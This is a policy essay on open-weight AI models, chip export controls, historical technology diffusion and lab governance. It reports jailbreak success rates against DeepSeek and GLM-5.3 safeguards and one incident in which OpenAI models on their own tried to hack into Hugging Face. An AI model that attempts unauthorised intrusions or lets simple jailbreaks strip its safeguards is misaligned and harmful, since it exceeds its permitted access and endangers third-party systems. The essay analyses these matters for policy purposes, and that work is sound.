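The American government has more say over compute than any AI company does, because it restricts exports of advanced chips and of the machines that make them. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as telling investors in May that China has 5 percent of America's compute, which puts it two years behind. He also said that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the chips Huawei produces have 4 percent of the total processing power of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

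The restrictions do not fully keep advanced chips from Chinese developers. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia chips covered by the controls. Some access may be lawful. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, where American law governs the sale of a chip but not its use from abroad.

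Anthropic believes that closing these loopholes and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It would profit from such a lead, and its estimate describes a scenario it hopes policymakers will bring about. An article in Just Security argues that export controls may delay competitors but can no longer decide who leads in AI, because open releases let developers on every continent build on each other's work. Delay still matters for the replacement argument, because controls that added six months to the lag would give defenders six more months, even if they didn't affect who eventually led.

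Chip controls may also encourage the open releases that American officials worry about. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, that publishing a model's weights lets other companies run it on hardware they have already paid for. He thinks the restrictions don't fully explain Chinese openness, but they make it more attractive.

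### Stolen weights and secrets

A thief who copied a closed model's weights would have the model immediately. There is little public evidence that such theft has helped open-weight developers. When Anthropic explains how Chinese labs have stayed close, it names only two illicit routes, access to restricted chips and distillation. Anthropic is campaigning for tougher measures against those labs, so it would have good reason to mention stolen weights if it could show that they mattered.

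The risk still matters in judging a lab's leaders, because they largely control its security. A board could persuade a chief executive to withhold a dangerous model, and an intruder could still steal it. A government that stole a model would probably keep it secret, so the theft wouldn't show up in any measurement of open models. Chinese officials have the same worry about their own country's companies. Cheung and Wang cite a Reuters report that officials at meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as offences under the National Security Law.

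### Money

The four largest American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts invested under $40 billion. Smaller developers depend on investors and customers. Z.AI has reportedly reached annual revenue of about $1 billion, helped by a strong business installing models on customers' own machines. Lambert says Z.AI's benchmark scores directly affect its share price, so good scores make it easier to raise capital, which gives the company some reason to favour tests the public can see.

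By August 2026 the Chinese developers had raised their prices. 吕 (2026) reported in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* that DeepSeek raised the peak price of output from V4 Pro from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens, and that Kimi K3 cost two to three times as much as its predecessor. Over the same weeks OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80 percent, and Anthropic priced Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5. 吕 attributes the American cuts to competition from Kimi and DeepSeek. The cuts also give the closed labs some influence over how far open models lag, since a customer who returns to a cheaper GPT no longer helps pay for the next open model.

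The Chinese government could make up lost revenue. Its support has played a substantial part in open-weight development so far, but there is "no guarantee it will continue" (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025).

### What the weights do not supply

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters. Its smallest practical version needs 217 gigabytes, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). That is about 2.3 bits per parameter, compared with the 16 that developers commonly use, and such severe compression usually reduces quality somewhat. Kimi K3 is nearly four times as large, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to 1.4 terabytes, its weights would need 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

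Epoch AI has found that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. This happens because developers keep making smaller models that match the scores of earlier, larger ones, not because home computers can run models as large as Kimi K3. Smaller models tend to know fewer facts, so equal scores may overstate how similar the two are. But if a capability is dangerous in anyone's hands, the finding means that model size protects the public for only a limited time.

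Until then, most people will rent. AISI put the cost of its long simulated attack at $1.19 a run with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, before DeepSeek raised its prices in August. If the total cost rose in proportion to the peak price of output, a run would now cost a little over $5, still about a sixteenth of the cost with Opus. The developer of an open-weight model can't raise prices much, because other companies can host the same model and charge less.

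One person can therefore use an open model cheaply, but running one at scale is expensive. A thousand GLM-5.2 runs would cost $46,000 at AISI's prices, which an extortion gang could afford. A million would cost $46 million and need a great deal of hardware at once. Moonshot had Kimi K3's weights before anyone else and still couldn't serve its own customers. Data centres are the scarce resource for a lab that wants huge numbers of copies to speed up its research, or a state that wants to watch its whole population.

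An engineer at Zhipu used this point to defend open releases. The engineer told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the compute to threaten China's national security with a published model, and that the one country with enough, the United States, already has stronger models. The argument works for threats that need enormous scale, but not for the gang with $46,000.

Skill is scarce too. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that when Anthropic used Mythos to find alarming flaws, it had a team of security experts and a frontier lab's compute as well as a new model. The weights also don't include what is needed to build a successor. People who downloaded GLM-5.3 got the model Z.AI trained with reinforcement learning, without the environments used to train it, so they can adapt the model but would struggle to repeat the improvement from GLM-5.2.

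### Whether developers will keep publishing

Chips, money and distillation affect how good a follower's model is. Its developer then decides whether to release the weights, and companies change their minds about this. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay titled "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing to release its next generation of models as closed, with open versions to come "eventually". Baidu switched from closed to open models after DeepSeek's success. Alibaba kept its strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed, then published the weights of its top Qwen 3.8 model.

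Moonshot's motives seem mostly commercial. Publishing spreads Kimi far beyond the company's own servers, and Moonshot still sells subscriptions and seeks a share of the revenue from outside companies that host its models. Z.AI's product director, Li Zixuan, has said that its flagship model was closed in 2024 and that DeepSeek's fame persuaded the leadership to open it. Li added that American customers would not buy access hosted by a Chinese company, because "people just don't accept your API". *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the strategy to Huawei's in telecoms, where the profit comes from what is sold alongside the free product. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) adds another motive, the wish to undermine American labs' revenue.

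Several of these motives would weaken if the companies succeeded. A developer with plenty of chips and a famous name has less need of other people's servers or publicity. Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, has more to gain from keeping customers on its own service, and Webster thinks this is the most likely reason for its closed Qwen release. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, an article in The Strategist, reports that the debate can also split labs down the middle. It cites technicians at Moonshot who described the company's research team as favouring open source.

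The Chinese government can stop open model releases. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, the day after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster points out that Xi then turned to risk awareness and "controllability", and ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster reads this as a sign that Beijing wants both openness and security and hasn't decided how to balance them, though many commentators took Xi's call for openness as a firm commitment.

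Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead the Chinese government to act against open releases, because the state already monitors its internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. More likely triggers seem to be a cyberattack on Chinese systems, damage to the country's reputation, or a demonstration that a model could help make a pathogen. Even then, officials might require particular safeguards instead of banning releases.

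Measures for a stricter policy are under discussion in China, but none has become law. At a Supreme People's Court round table in May, the scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers of regulation. Developers would register basic open-source technology with regulators, submit frontier technology to security assessment and export controls, and in principle not publish technology that bears on national security. Regulators led by the Ministry of Commerce have also discussed limits on sending model weights abroad, according to a *Financial Times* report that the podcast Trivium China examined.

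A recent case gives some idea of how high the threshold for blocking a release is. On 17 August Webster asked whether officials would really accept the spread of abilities like those of Mythos. Eleven days later Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider capable of the same kind of autonomous attack. Beijing evidently allowed the release. Open releases will probably continue for now, but a single bad incident could end them for the most capable models.

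American labs have some influence here too. Several Chinese experts told Webster that if AI systems turn out to be dangerous in unexpected ways, the Americans will probably find out first, which gives Beijing time to react. Beijing will only have that time if the American labs are open about what went wrong.

### How open-weight developers handle the risk

The leaders of Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek make the least reversible decision in the industry when they publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterward. *GLM-5.3* had more than 400,000 downloads in one month, and other people had already posted 37 compressed versions. Many of the questions people ask about the character and oversight of American lab leaders apply at least as strongly to the leaders of these companies.

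Leading Chinese labs' safety record is poor but improving in places. Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 such labs had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CAISI found that a version of DeepSeek-R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique (a way of wording requests to get round refusals), compared with 8 percent for American models. British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks when they told it to, and published that finding a few days before Moonshot uploaded the weights on 27 July.

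Z.AI has been more careful. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, Axios reported. Subscribers to its coding service could use the model immediately, and selected security partners examined it in controlled settings. Z.AI released the weights on 28 August. It wrote in the model card that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected", which is a little odd, given that it had deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks.

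Z.AI also contributed to defence by looking for flaws to fix. Working with more than ten security teams, it found 2,436 apparent vulnerabilities in 269 software projects and rated 1,097 of them medium or high severity. It began reporting the vulnerabilities to China's national vulnerability databases.

Two weeks could not solve the basic problem, which is that most of Z.AI's safeguards don't come with the model's weights. The company screens risky requests, monitors the model's work and trains it to refuse malicious tasks, according to the journalists Baptista and Chen. Only the trained refusals remain when others run the model themselves. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.AI,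 chose the tests, but the result fits what CAISI had found with other Chinese models. CAISI had called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed".

### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

After Kimi K3 came out, reports suggested that some American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies signed a letter defending open weights, which argued that open models widen access to the AI economy, strengthen competition and give customers more control. They also claimed that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. They wanted targeted legal and commercial remedies for distillation.

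An incident from the same month gives some support to the claim about defenders. OpenAI models tried on their own to hack into Hugging Face, which used open-weight models to help fend them off. Z.AI makes a similar case for smaller security teams and volunteer maintainers of open-source software, who might never get onto a closed lab's list of trusted partners.

Some critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Anthropic replied with a statement in the voice of its chief executive, Amodei, who wrote that the company had never asked for a ban and that one would do little good because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or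 closed.

Amodei accepted most of the letter's economic case but not its claims about safety. In biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it could take years. The signatories may be right about software, where defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws, but wrong about pathogens. Amodei wants pre-release tests to settle such questions, but testing what a model can do won't by itself show whether it would help attackers or defenders more.

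The charge of protectionism is serious because open models have put pressure on American prices, and chip controls and action against distillation would both hold back Anthropic's competitors. But a ban would have protected the company's home market more directly, and Anthropic argued against one. Its proposed tests would apply to its own models and exempt less capable ones from start-ups and universities. A commercial motive is a reason to check Anthropic's figures, such as the lead of 12 to 24 months, but it doesn't show that the company is wrong about the risks of publishing weights. Z.AI considered those risks serious enough to delay a release.

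Amodei concedes that the tests would have to be global and the Chinese government would have to take part. Limited agreement may be possible on biological weapons, according to the statement, because preventing them is in China's interest too. Without an agreement, American rules could cover Amazon's or Meta's open models, but Beijing and the companies that make Kimi and GLM would still decide about those models. Cheung and Wang say Washington currently has no legal tool for controlling published weights. The one rule that would have required licences to export model weights exempted those already published, and the government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect.

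## What earlier technologies show about how fast capabilities spread

The replacement argument depends on two assumptions, that others will copy a capability quickly and that the first holder's conduct will then stop mattering. Open-weight models are too recent to test the second assumption. Older technologies allow a better test because their first holders lost the lead decades ago.

How fast a capability spreads depends on whether we count people who know how it works, people who possess it, or people who use it at scale. Physicists in dozens of countries know roughly how an atomic bomb works, but only nine governments have one and only two have more than a thousand. Knowledge usually spreads first and large-scale use last. Open-weight models change this order, because someone can possess Kimi K3 by downloading it, without knowing how to build it.

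### Nuclear weapons

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, much sooner than expected, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. One of the spies who helped was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos. He gave the Soviets a sketch of the American bomb with its important dimensions and told them about implosion, which uses ordinary explosives to squeeze the nuclear material until it detonates.

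Estimates of how much time the spying saved are fairly close. Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, put it at one to two years, according to a 1950 newspaper report, *GREAT HELP GIVEN RUSSIA BY BRITISH SPY*. Flerov, a physicist who had worked on the Soviet bomb, told an interviewer "maybe one or two years at most", according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a Carnegie Quarterly account of the historian David Holloway's research, gives a slightly higher estimate, putting a Soviet bomb without espionage at 1951 or 1952. Unlike the Soviet scientists, Dean had no obvious reason to play down the spies' contribution.

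The sketch saved so little time because, as Flerov pointed out, the Soviet Union still had to make its own explosives, reactors and plutonium. Dean thought only about 150 people in the United States knew how to make the bomb, while the CIA estimated in 1950 that as many as 460,000 people were working on the Soviet one.

Disbelief slowed the Soviet project too. Lavrentii Beria, the secret police chief, suspected that his own spies' reports were an American trick to waste Soviet resources. Stalin funded the project heavily only after the United States had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He then told its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like." The American decision to use the bomb may therefore have sped up the Soviet project, as an AI lab's announcement can spur its competitors. Holloway doubts that different American conduct would have prevented a Soviet bomb altogether.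 The American monopoly worried Stalin, and Holloway thinks he would have wanted his own bomb even if Washington had kept him fully informed.

The nuclear monopoly also gave the United States less leverage than it might seem. The country had nine bombs in 1946 and thirteen in 1947, far too few to seriously threaten a country the size of the Soviet Union, and Stalin knew this from Fuchs. Soviet negotiators took a hard line over Berlin and Eastern Europe despite the monopoly.

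The case so far mostly favours the sceptic, but after 1949 nuclear weapons spread far more slowly than people feared. President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) counts ten countries that have ever acquired them, out of dozens able to do so. South Africa, one of the ten, later dismantled its arsenal.

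The first nuclear powers helped set up arrangements that probably limited the spread of nuclear weapons. The American "Atoms for Peace" programme, which began in 1953, spread civilian nuclear technology. It probably helped some countries towards a bomb, but it also produced much of the system that later held others back. The International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium, which are hard to make and possible to count. The treaty was not the only reason more countries didn't build a bomb, because many didn't want one or relied on an ally's.

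The system is weakening. In May 2026 the treaty's members ended their third review conference in a row without agreeing on a final document, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Even so, the system has outlasted the American monopoly by more than half a century.

### Encryption

Encryption is a closer match for model weights because it is software that anyone can copy. Until the 1970s, American encryption was almost entirely a government matter. Then publicly funded academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA) feared that its wide use would make foreign messages unreadable.

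According to Vermeer, the agency tried and failed to persuade the National Science Foundation to stop funding the research. It then warned the engineers' association IEEE that a symposium on cryptography would break arms export rules, which led to bad press and hearings in Congress. In 1979 it changed course and began talking to universities, which came to accept a limited security review of their research. This worked for a while because the academics agreed that the government had a legitimate concern.

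Most US controls on exporting encryption didn't survive the growth of the internet. For about two decades the government classified encryption products as munitions. Companies could not export strong ones without including a way for the authorities to obtain the key. Banks, hospitals and online shops needed strong encryption, and foreign firms without such rules took business from American ones. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP, a strong email encryption program, and copies soon turned up abroad. A 1996 National Academies report concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the drawbacks. Court cases on free speech also weakened the controls, and the government dropped most of them within a few years.

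The controls probably slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but determined users, the people the government most wanted to stop, could still get it. The delay mainly affected ordinary users and companies, whose communications stayed easier to attack. There is a serious risk that controls on copying model weights would have the same result.

The analogy between encryption and AI has limits. Encryption mainly protects people, so delaying its spread does harm, whereas delaying the spread of a tool for attacking other people's computers may do good. The largest AI models also need a data centre, while an encryption program runs on any office computer, so people could use it at scale almost as soon as they had it.

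The controls also had an unintended effect. To satisfy them, engineers built a weak "export-grade" option into widely used security standards, and much of the world's software kept it after the rules had gone. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using its weak keys. Vermeer reports a related flaw from 2023 in a radio standard that emergency services use. The first holder's decisions continued to matter here, by making everyone less safe.

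### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms. Some worried that altered microbes might escape from a lab and cause cancer, and they stopped certain experiments. A committee of scientists then asked colleagues everywhere to do the same until someone had assessed the danger. About 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed that the work should resume under restrictions. American guidelines soon incorporated their recommendations.

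Vermeer quotes a later account by Paul Berg that academic and industrial laboratories universally observed the pause. Berg had led the call for the pause, so he isn't a neutral witness, but the meeting is widely regarded as a success.

The technique was neither secret nor very expensive, so many laboratories could have ignored the pause. Each could have reasoned that its own restraint would achieve nothing if others carried on, but they still held back. This is the best historical evidence against the idea that restraint is pointless once others have the same ability, and it shows that early holders of a technology can set rules for those who come later.

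Those biologists had advantages that AI companies lack. They were few, many knew each other, and most depended on public grants, which an agency could withdraw. Little money was at stake at the time. The pause was short, and regulators relaxed the rules when the feared dangers failed to appear, so laboratories lost little by complying.

Asilomar also looks more successful if one leaves out weapons, as Vermeer deliberately does. The Soviet delegates joined the consensus in 1975, but around the same time their government was building Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. Scientists' rules for open research did not constrain the state's secret work.

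The example still influenced scientists forty years later, when they called for another pause after a precise gene-editing tool called CRISPR-Cas9 made it feasible to alter human embryos. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies from edited embryos. Some other researchers had known about the plan and hadn't stopped it. A Chinese court later sentenced the scientist to three years in prison for breaking the country's regulations. Rules from an earlier period couldn't prevent the act, but they may have helped ensure that it had consequences.

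### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It published a small version first and larger ones over the following months. In August two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which they had made using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

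It took about six months for two students to copy GPT-2. OpenAI had described the method, the training text came from public web pages, and the computing was affordable. Nobody can tell whether the delay prevented any harm, partly because GPT-2 turned out not to be very dangerous. But OpenAI had established that a lab could hold back a model for safety reasons, and from 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through its own service.

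GPT-3 took much longer to copy. The dates here come from Ben Cottier's case studies of nine similar models in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later. The first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 and share the weights was Meta's OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier counted it as equally good because it scored only about 2 percent lower on the benchmarks used to test both models. Researchers still had to apply to Meta for the weights.

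OpenAI had published GPT-3's design and training settings, but others still faced obstacles to copying it. Cottier found that the main one was the price of compute, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train such large models. He estimated that OpenAI spent $49 million on compute, including failed attempts and preliminary experiments, and that Meta spent $6 million two years later. Much of the saving came from better chips. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, also tried to copy GPT-3 but failed.

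Google and DeepMind had plenty of money and engineers. Cottier thinks they were held back because they hadn't realised that such models were useful and would keep improving with size. He estimates that if OpenAI hadn't published, another group would have taken about six months to discover this, with a range of one to eighteen months. OpenAI and DeepMind delayed publication by about four and nine months respectively, partly to keep powerful models from spreading. Cottier believes these delays slowed the spread significantly, but he didn't calculate by how much.

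These cases weaken the replacement argument. Students could replace GPT-2, but only a rich company could replace GPT-3, and that took almost two years. The lag of a few months in 2026 is therefore recent, and it could change again if compute became scarcer or developers stopped publishing.

### Averages over two centuries

Economists have tried to measure how fast technologies typically spread by studying many at once, since a handful of famous cases can't show this. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

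Few countries recorded when they first used a steamship or a telephone, so the economists inferred the date from the pattern of later growth. In their model, a country that has just adopted a technology gains a lot from each improved version, so use rises steeply and then levels off. If use is still rising steeply in a given year, the country probably started late. In their 2008 draft, for example, the growth of powered merchant fleets implies that the United States adopted powered ships in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

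Comin and Hobijn found in the draft that the lag had been shrinking for two hundred years. A technology invented ten years later reached countries 4.3 years faster on average. Differences between technologies accounted for 54 percent of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for 18 percent (most of the rest was overlap or unexplained). Because the lag depends so much on the technology, there is reason to be careful with any general rule about how quickly capabilities spread.

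*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a more recent paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, applied a similar method to a larger set of 31 technologies in 139 countries. It found an average lag of 41 years, with a very wide range.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 117 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
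| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

These figures aren't comparable to the four-month lag of open-weight models. The economists measured how long a product took to come into use in a country, usually when somebody was eager to sell it, rather than how long a competitor took to copy something its owner was withholding. The lags also start at invention, when a technology may be almost useless. Solar power has such a long lag mainly because solar cells were very expensive for decades. The 4G data include everyone within reach of a network, whether or not they own a phone.

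A technology can reach poor countries soon after rich ones and still be used much less there, and the gap in use can grow. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies, while falling further behind in how much they used them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use a typical technology about 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones. Mobile networks are an exception, with developing economies matching or exceeding advanced ones.

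### Money, organisation and skills

Military history helps explain why some holders of a technology get much more out of it than others. Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that adopting a new way of fighting requires both money for equipment and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. Innovations that require only money tend to favour rich countries, while cheap but disruptive ones can favour newcomers because established forces find it harder to change.

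The book compares who did and didn't adopt four innovations: aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons, modern battle fleets and suicide terrorism. Carriers required a lot of money and reorganisation, and very few navies learned to fight with them. Suicide bombing costs little, yet several long-established armed groups, such as the Provisional IRA, never adopted it. Horowitz attributes this to settled habits and uses a group's age to measure how rigid it is. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, think age is a poor measure and propose size instead. The choice of measure affects how well the theory predicts which groups adopt an innovation, but both sides accept that an organisation's flexibility matters.

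This suggests that the same open-weight model will help some people much more than others. A criminal group that already runs extortion schemes has targets, accomplices and ways of collecting money, so it can easily put a better hacking model to use. Someone without any of these would have to acquire them first. The model may help with some of that work, so the comparison with older weapons becomes less reliable as models improve.

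The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies a similar idea to whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the larger gains in power come from general-purpose technologies, which are useful in almost every industry, and go to the country that spreads them most widely. Many strategists assume instead that a country gains power by dominating the most advanced industries. Ding compares three industrial revolutions between about 1780 and 2000 and supplements the histories with statistical tests.

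In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. A century later, Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economy. Ding thinks it didn't because the United States used computers across more of its economy. He thinks the deciding factor was how many ordinary engineers a country trained, so he expects the United States to be better placed than China to benefit from AI.

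If Ding is right, a lab that holds back a model for a few months does its country little harm, because broad adoption takes decades. This answers David Sacks's fear that restraint would let China win the AI race, although rules that slowed everyday use of AI for years could do more harm. Slow adoption offers little protection against sudden harms, because a single group can carry out a cyberattack before most companies have worked out how to use the same model. Ding's account also relies on the supply of trained people, which might matter less if AI systems did more of the engineering.

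### How well the analogies fit software

Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing, whereas each new nuclear bomb requires more enriched uranium or plutonium, and the tenth needs about as much as the first. An inspection system like the nuclear one could not stop people from sharing a file. Open-weight models resemble the encryption programs of the 1990s in how easily people can obtain them.

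The resemblance to nuclear technology is stronger for training a frontier model or running one at large scale, since both activities need scarce chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Vermeer finds that controls on physical things have generally worked better than controls on information. He suggests that nuclear-style rules might suit AI that is very dangerous, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on equipment that officials can monitor.

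Chips, however, are much harder to monitor than enriched uranium. Companies buy them in huge numbers for harmless purposes and rent them to strangers by the hour. A fixed limit on hardware would also weaken as chips improve, whereas a bomb still needs kilograms of uranium or plutonium eighty years after the first one. The chips Meta used for OPT-175B were up to six times as efficient as the ones OpenAI had used for GPT-3, so the same limit would have allowed several times as much AI training after two years.

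Running a model can also be much cheaper than building it. For models of GPT-3's size, Cottier estimated that the largest practical use would cost about 20 percent as much in compute as development, with a range of 10 to 68 percent. Generating as much text as 1 percent of a year's Twitter posts would have cost about $160,000 in compute and $250,000 in wages. One person with a suitable computer science education could have produced 150 million words in a day for $240. At those prices, a disinformation campaign could have been well within a small organisation's budget. Rethink Priorities concludes from these estimates that efforts to limit the spread of AI should concentrate on development, where the barriers are higher.

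### What the choice of cases hides

People tend to choose historical analogies that suit an argument they are already making. Vermeer chose his mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI. The atomic bomb and Asilomar are famous partly because they were dramatic. If a company once kept a dangerous invention to itself and nobody else ever found it, historians probably wouldn't know, so restraint may have been more effective than it appears from the historical record. Comin and Hobijn studied only major technologies that eventually spread around the world. Even among those, they obtained usable estimates for only about two-thirds of the country-technology pairs they examined.

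Secrecy can also make a lead look longer than it was. DeepMind had Gopher in December 2020 but didn't publish a paper about it until a year later. An outsider in the summer of 2021 would have thought that GPT-3 had led for more than a year, although Gopher, a better model, already existed. Cottier also left out leaks and espionage because he saw no sign that they had mattered for these models. He warns that he was generalising from a few cases in one narrow field.

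History does not justify a confident forecast that copies will always arrive within months. Students matched GPT-2 in half a year, but the Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb, and most countries have never acquired nuclear weapons. Copying was fast when the method was public and the materials were cheap, and slow when the copier needed something physical that was expensive or closely guarded, even if a spy had supplied a sketch of the design.

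History gives less support to the claim that the first holder's conduct stops mattering. The early decisions that outlasted the lead did so because something else kept them in place. Inspections and allies' promises of protection supported the nuclear treaty, and grant agencies supported the rules on recombinant DNA. The weak encryption keys survived because so much software already included them. A company's promise to itself has no such support unless regulators, customers or competitors take it up.

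## How to tell whether a board, trust or charter can restrain a lab's leaders

Someone who makes the replacement argument can accept that boards and trusts restrain a lab's leaders and still doubt that this achieves much. But if a chief executive can ignore the board and rewrite the company's promises at will, governing that lab is pointless whether or not anyone publishes open models. A funder or regulator should therefore check first that the arrangements bind. Five questions help, and they apply equally to a board, a trust or a safety committee:

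1. Can it remove the chief executive?
2. What do its members learn about new models, and how early?
3. Can it block a training run or a release?
4. Who can remove its members, or abolish it?
5. Has it ever used its powers when that cost the company something?

The best evidence is how a power has worked in the past, because a power that looks complete in a legal document can fail the first time anyone tries to use it, as happened at OpenAI.

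### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board kept control of the commercial arm that OpenAI later set up to raise money. On 17 November 2023 that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

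Nobody had legally overruled the board. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also expected to sell shares in a deal that the dismissal put in doubt. The directors could have held firm, but the company might have lost nearly all its staff.

The directors had also been poorly informed. Helen Toner, a director who voted to dismiss Altman, said on a 2024 podcast that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A board that doesn't know a release is coming can't question it, whatever powers it has.

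The crisis over the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 showed that employees and investors can have more say over who runs a lab than the people with the legal right to decide. But it doesn't prove the common claim that no board can stop a frontier lab, because an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about safety, had prompted the dismissal. The directors also gave the staff almost no explanation. A board that could point to a specific danger in a specific model might have kept more of the staff on its side, and asking for a delay is a much smaller step than dismissing a popular founder.

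### What regulators required of OpenAI in 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26 percent of the equity. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so they could have fought the change, and they asked for concessions in return for allowing it.

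The main text is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which lets only the foundation's board appoint directors of the commercial company. The board can also remove them, though Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the restructuring, notes that this power isn't exclusive. On safety and security issues, the commercial directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". On everything else, they can weigh profit as directors of other companies do.

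The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes and halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. It is less clear whether the committee could halt a training run. The memorandum gives it oversight of "model development and deployment" and an "effective approval right" over safety matters, but mentions a power to halt only for releases. The contract that sets out the approval right is not public.

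The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend every meeting of the commercial board and receives the information that board regularly gets, plus anything else it is told about AI safety. This is a big improvement on 2023. But if the executives don't tell the commercial board about a problem, these terms don't give Kolter a right to hear about it either.

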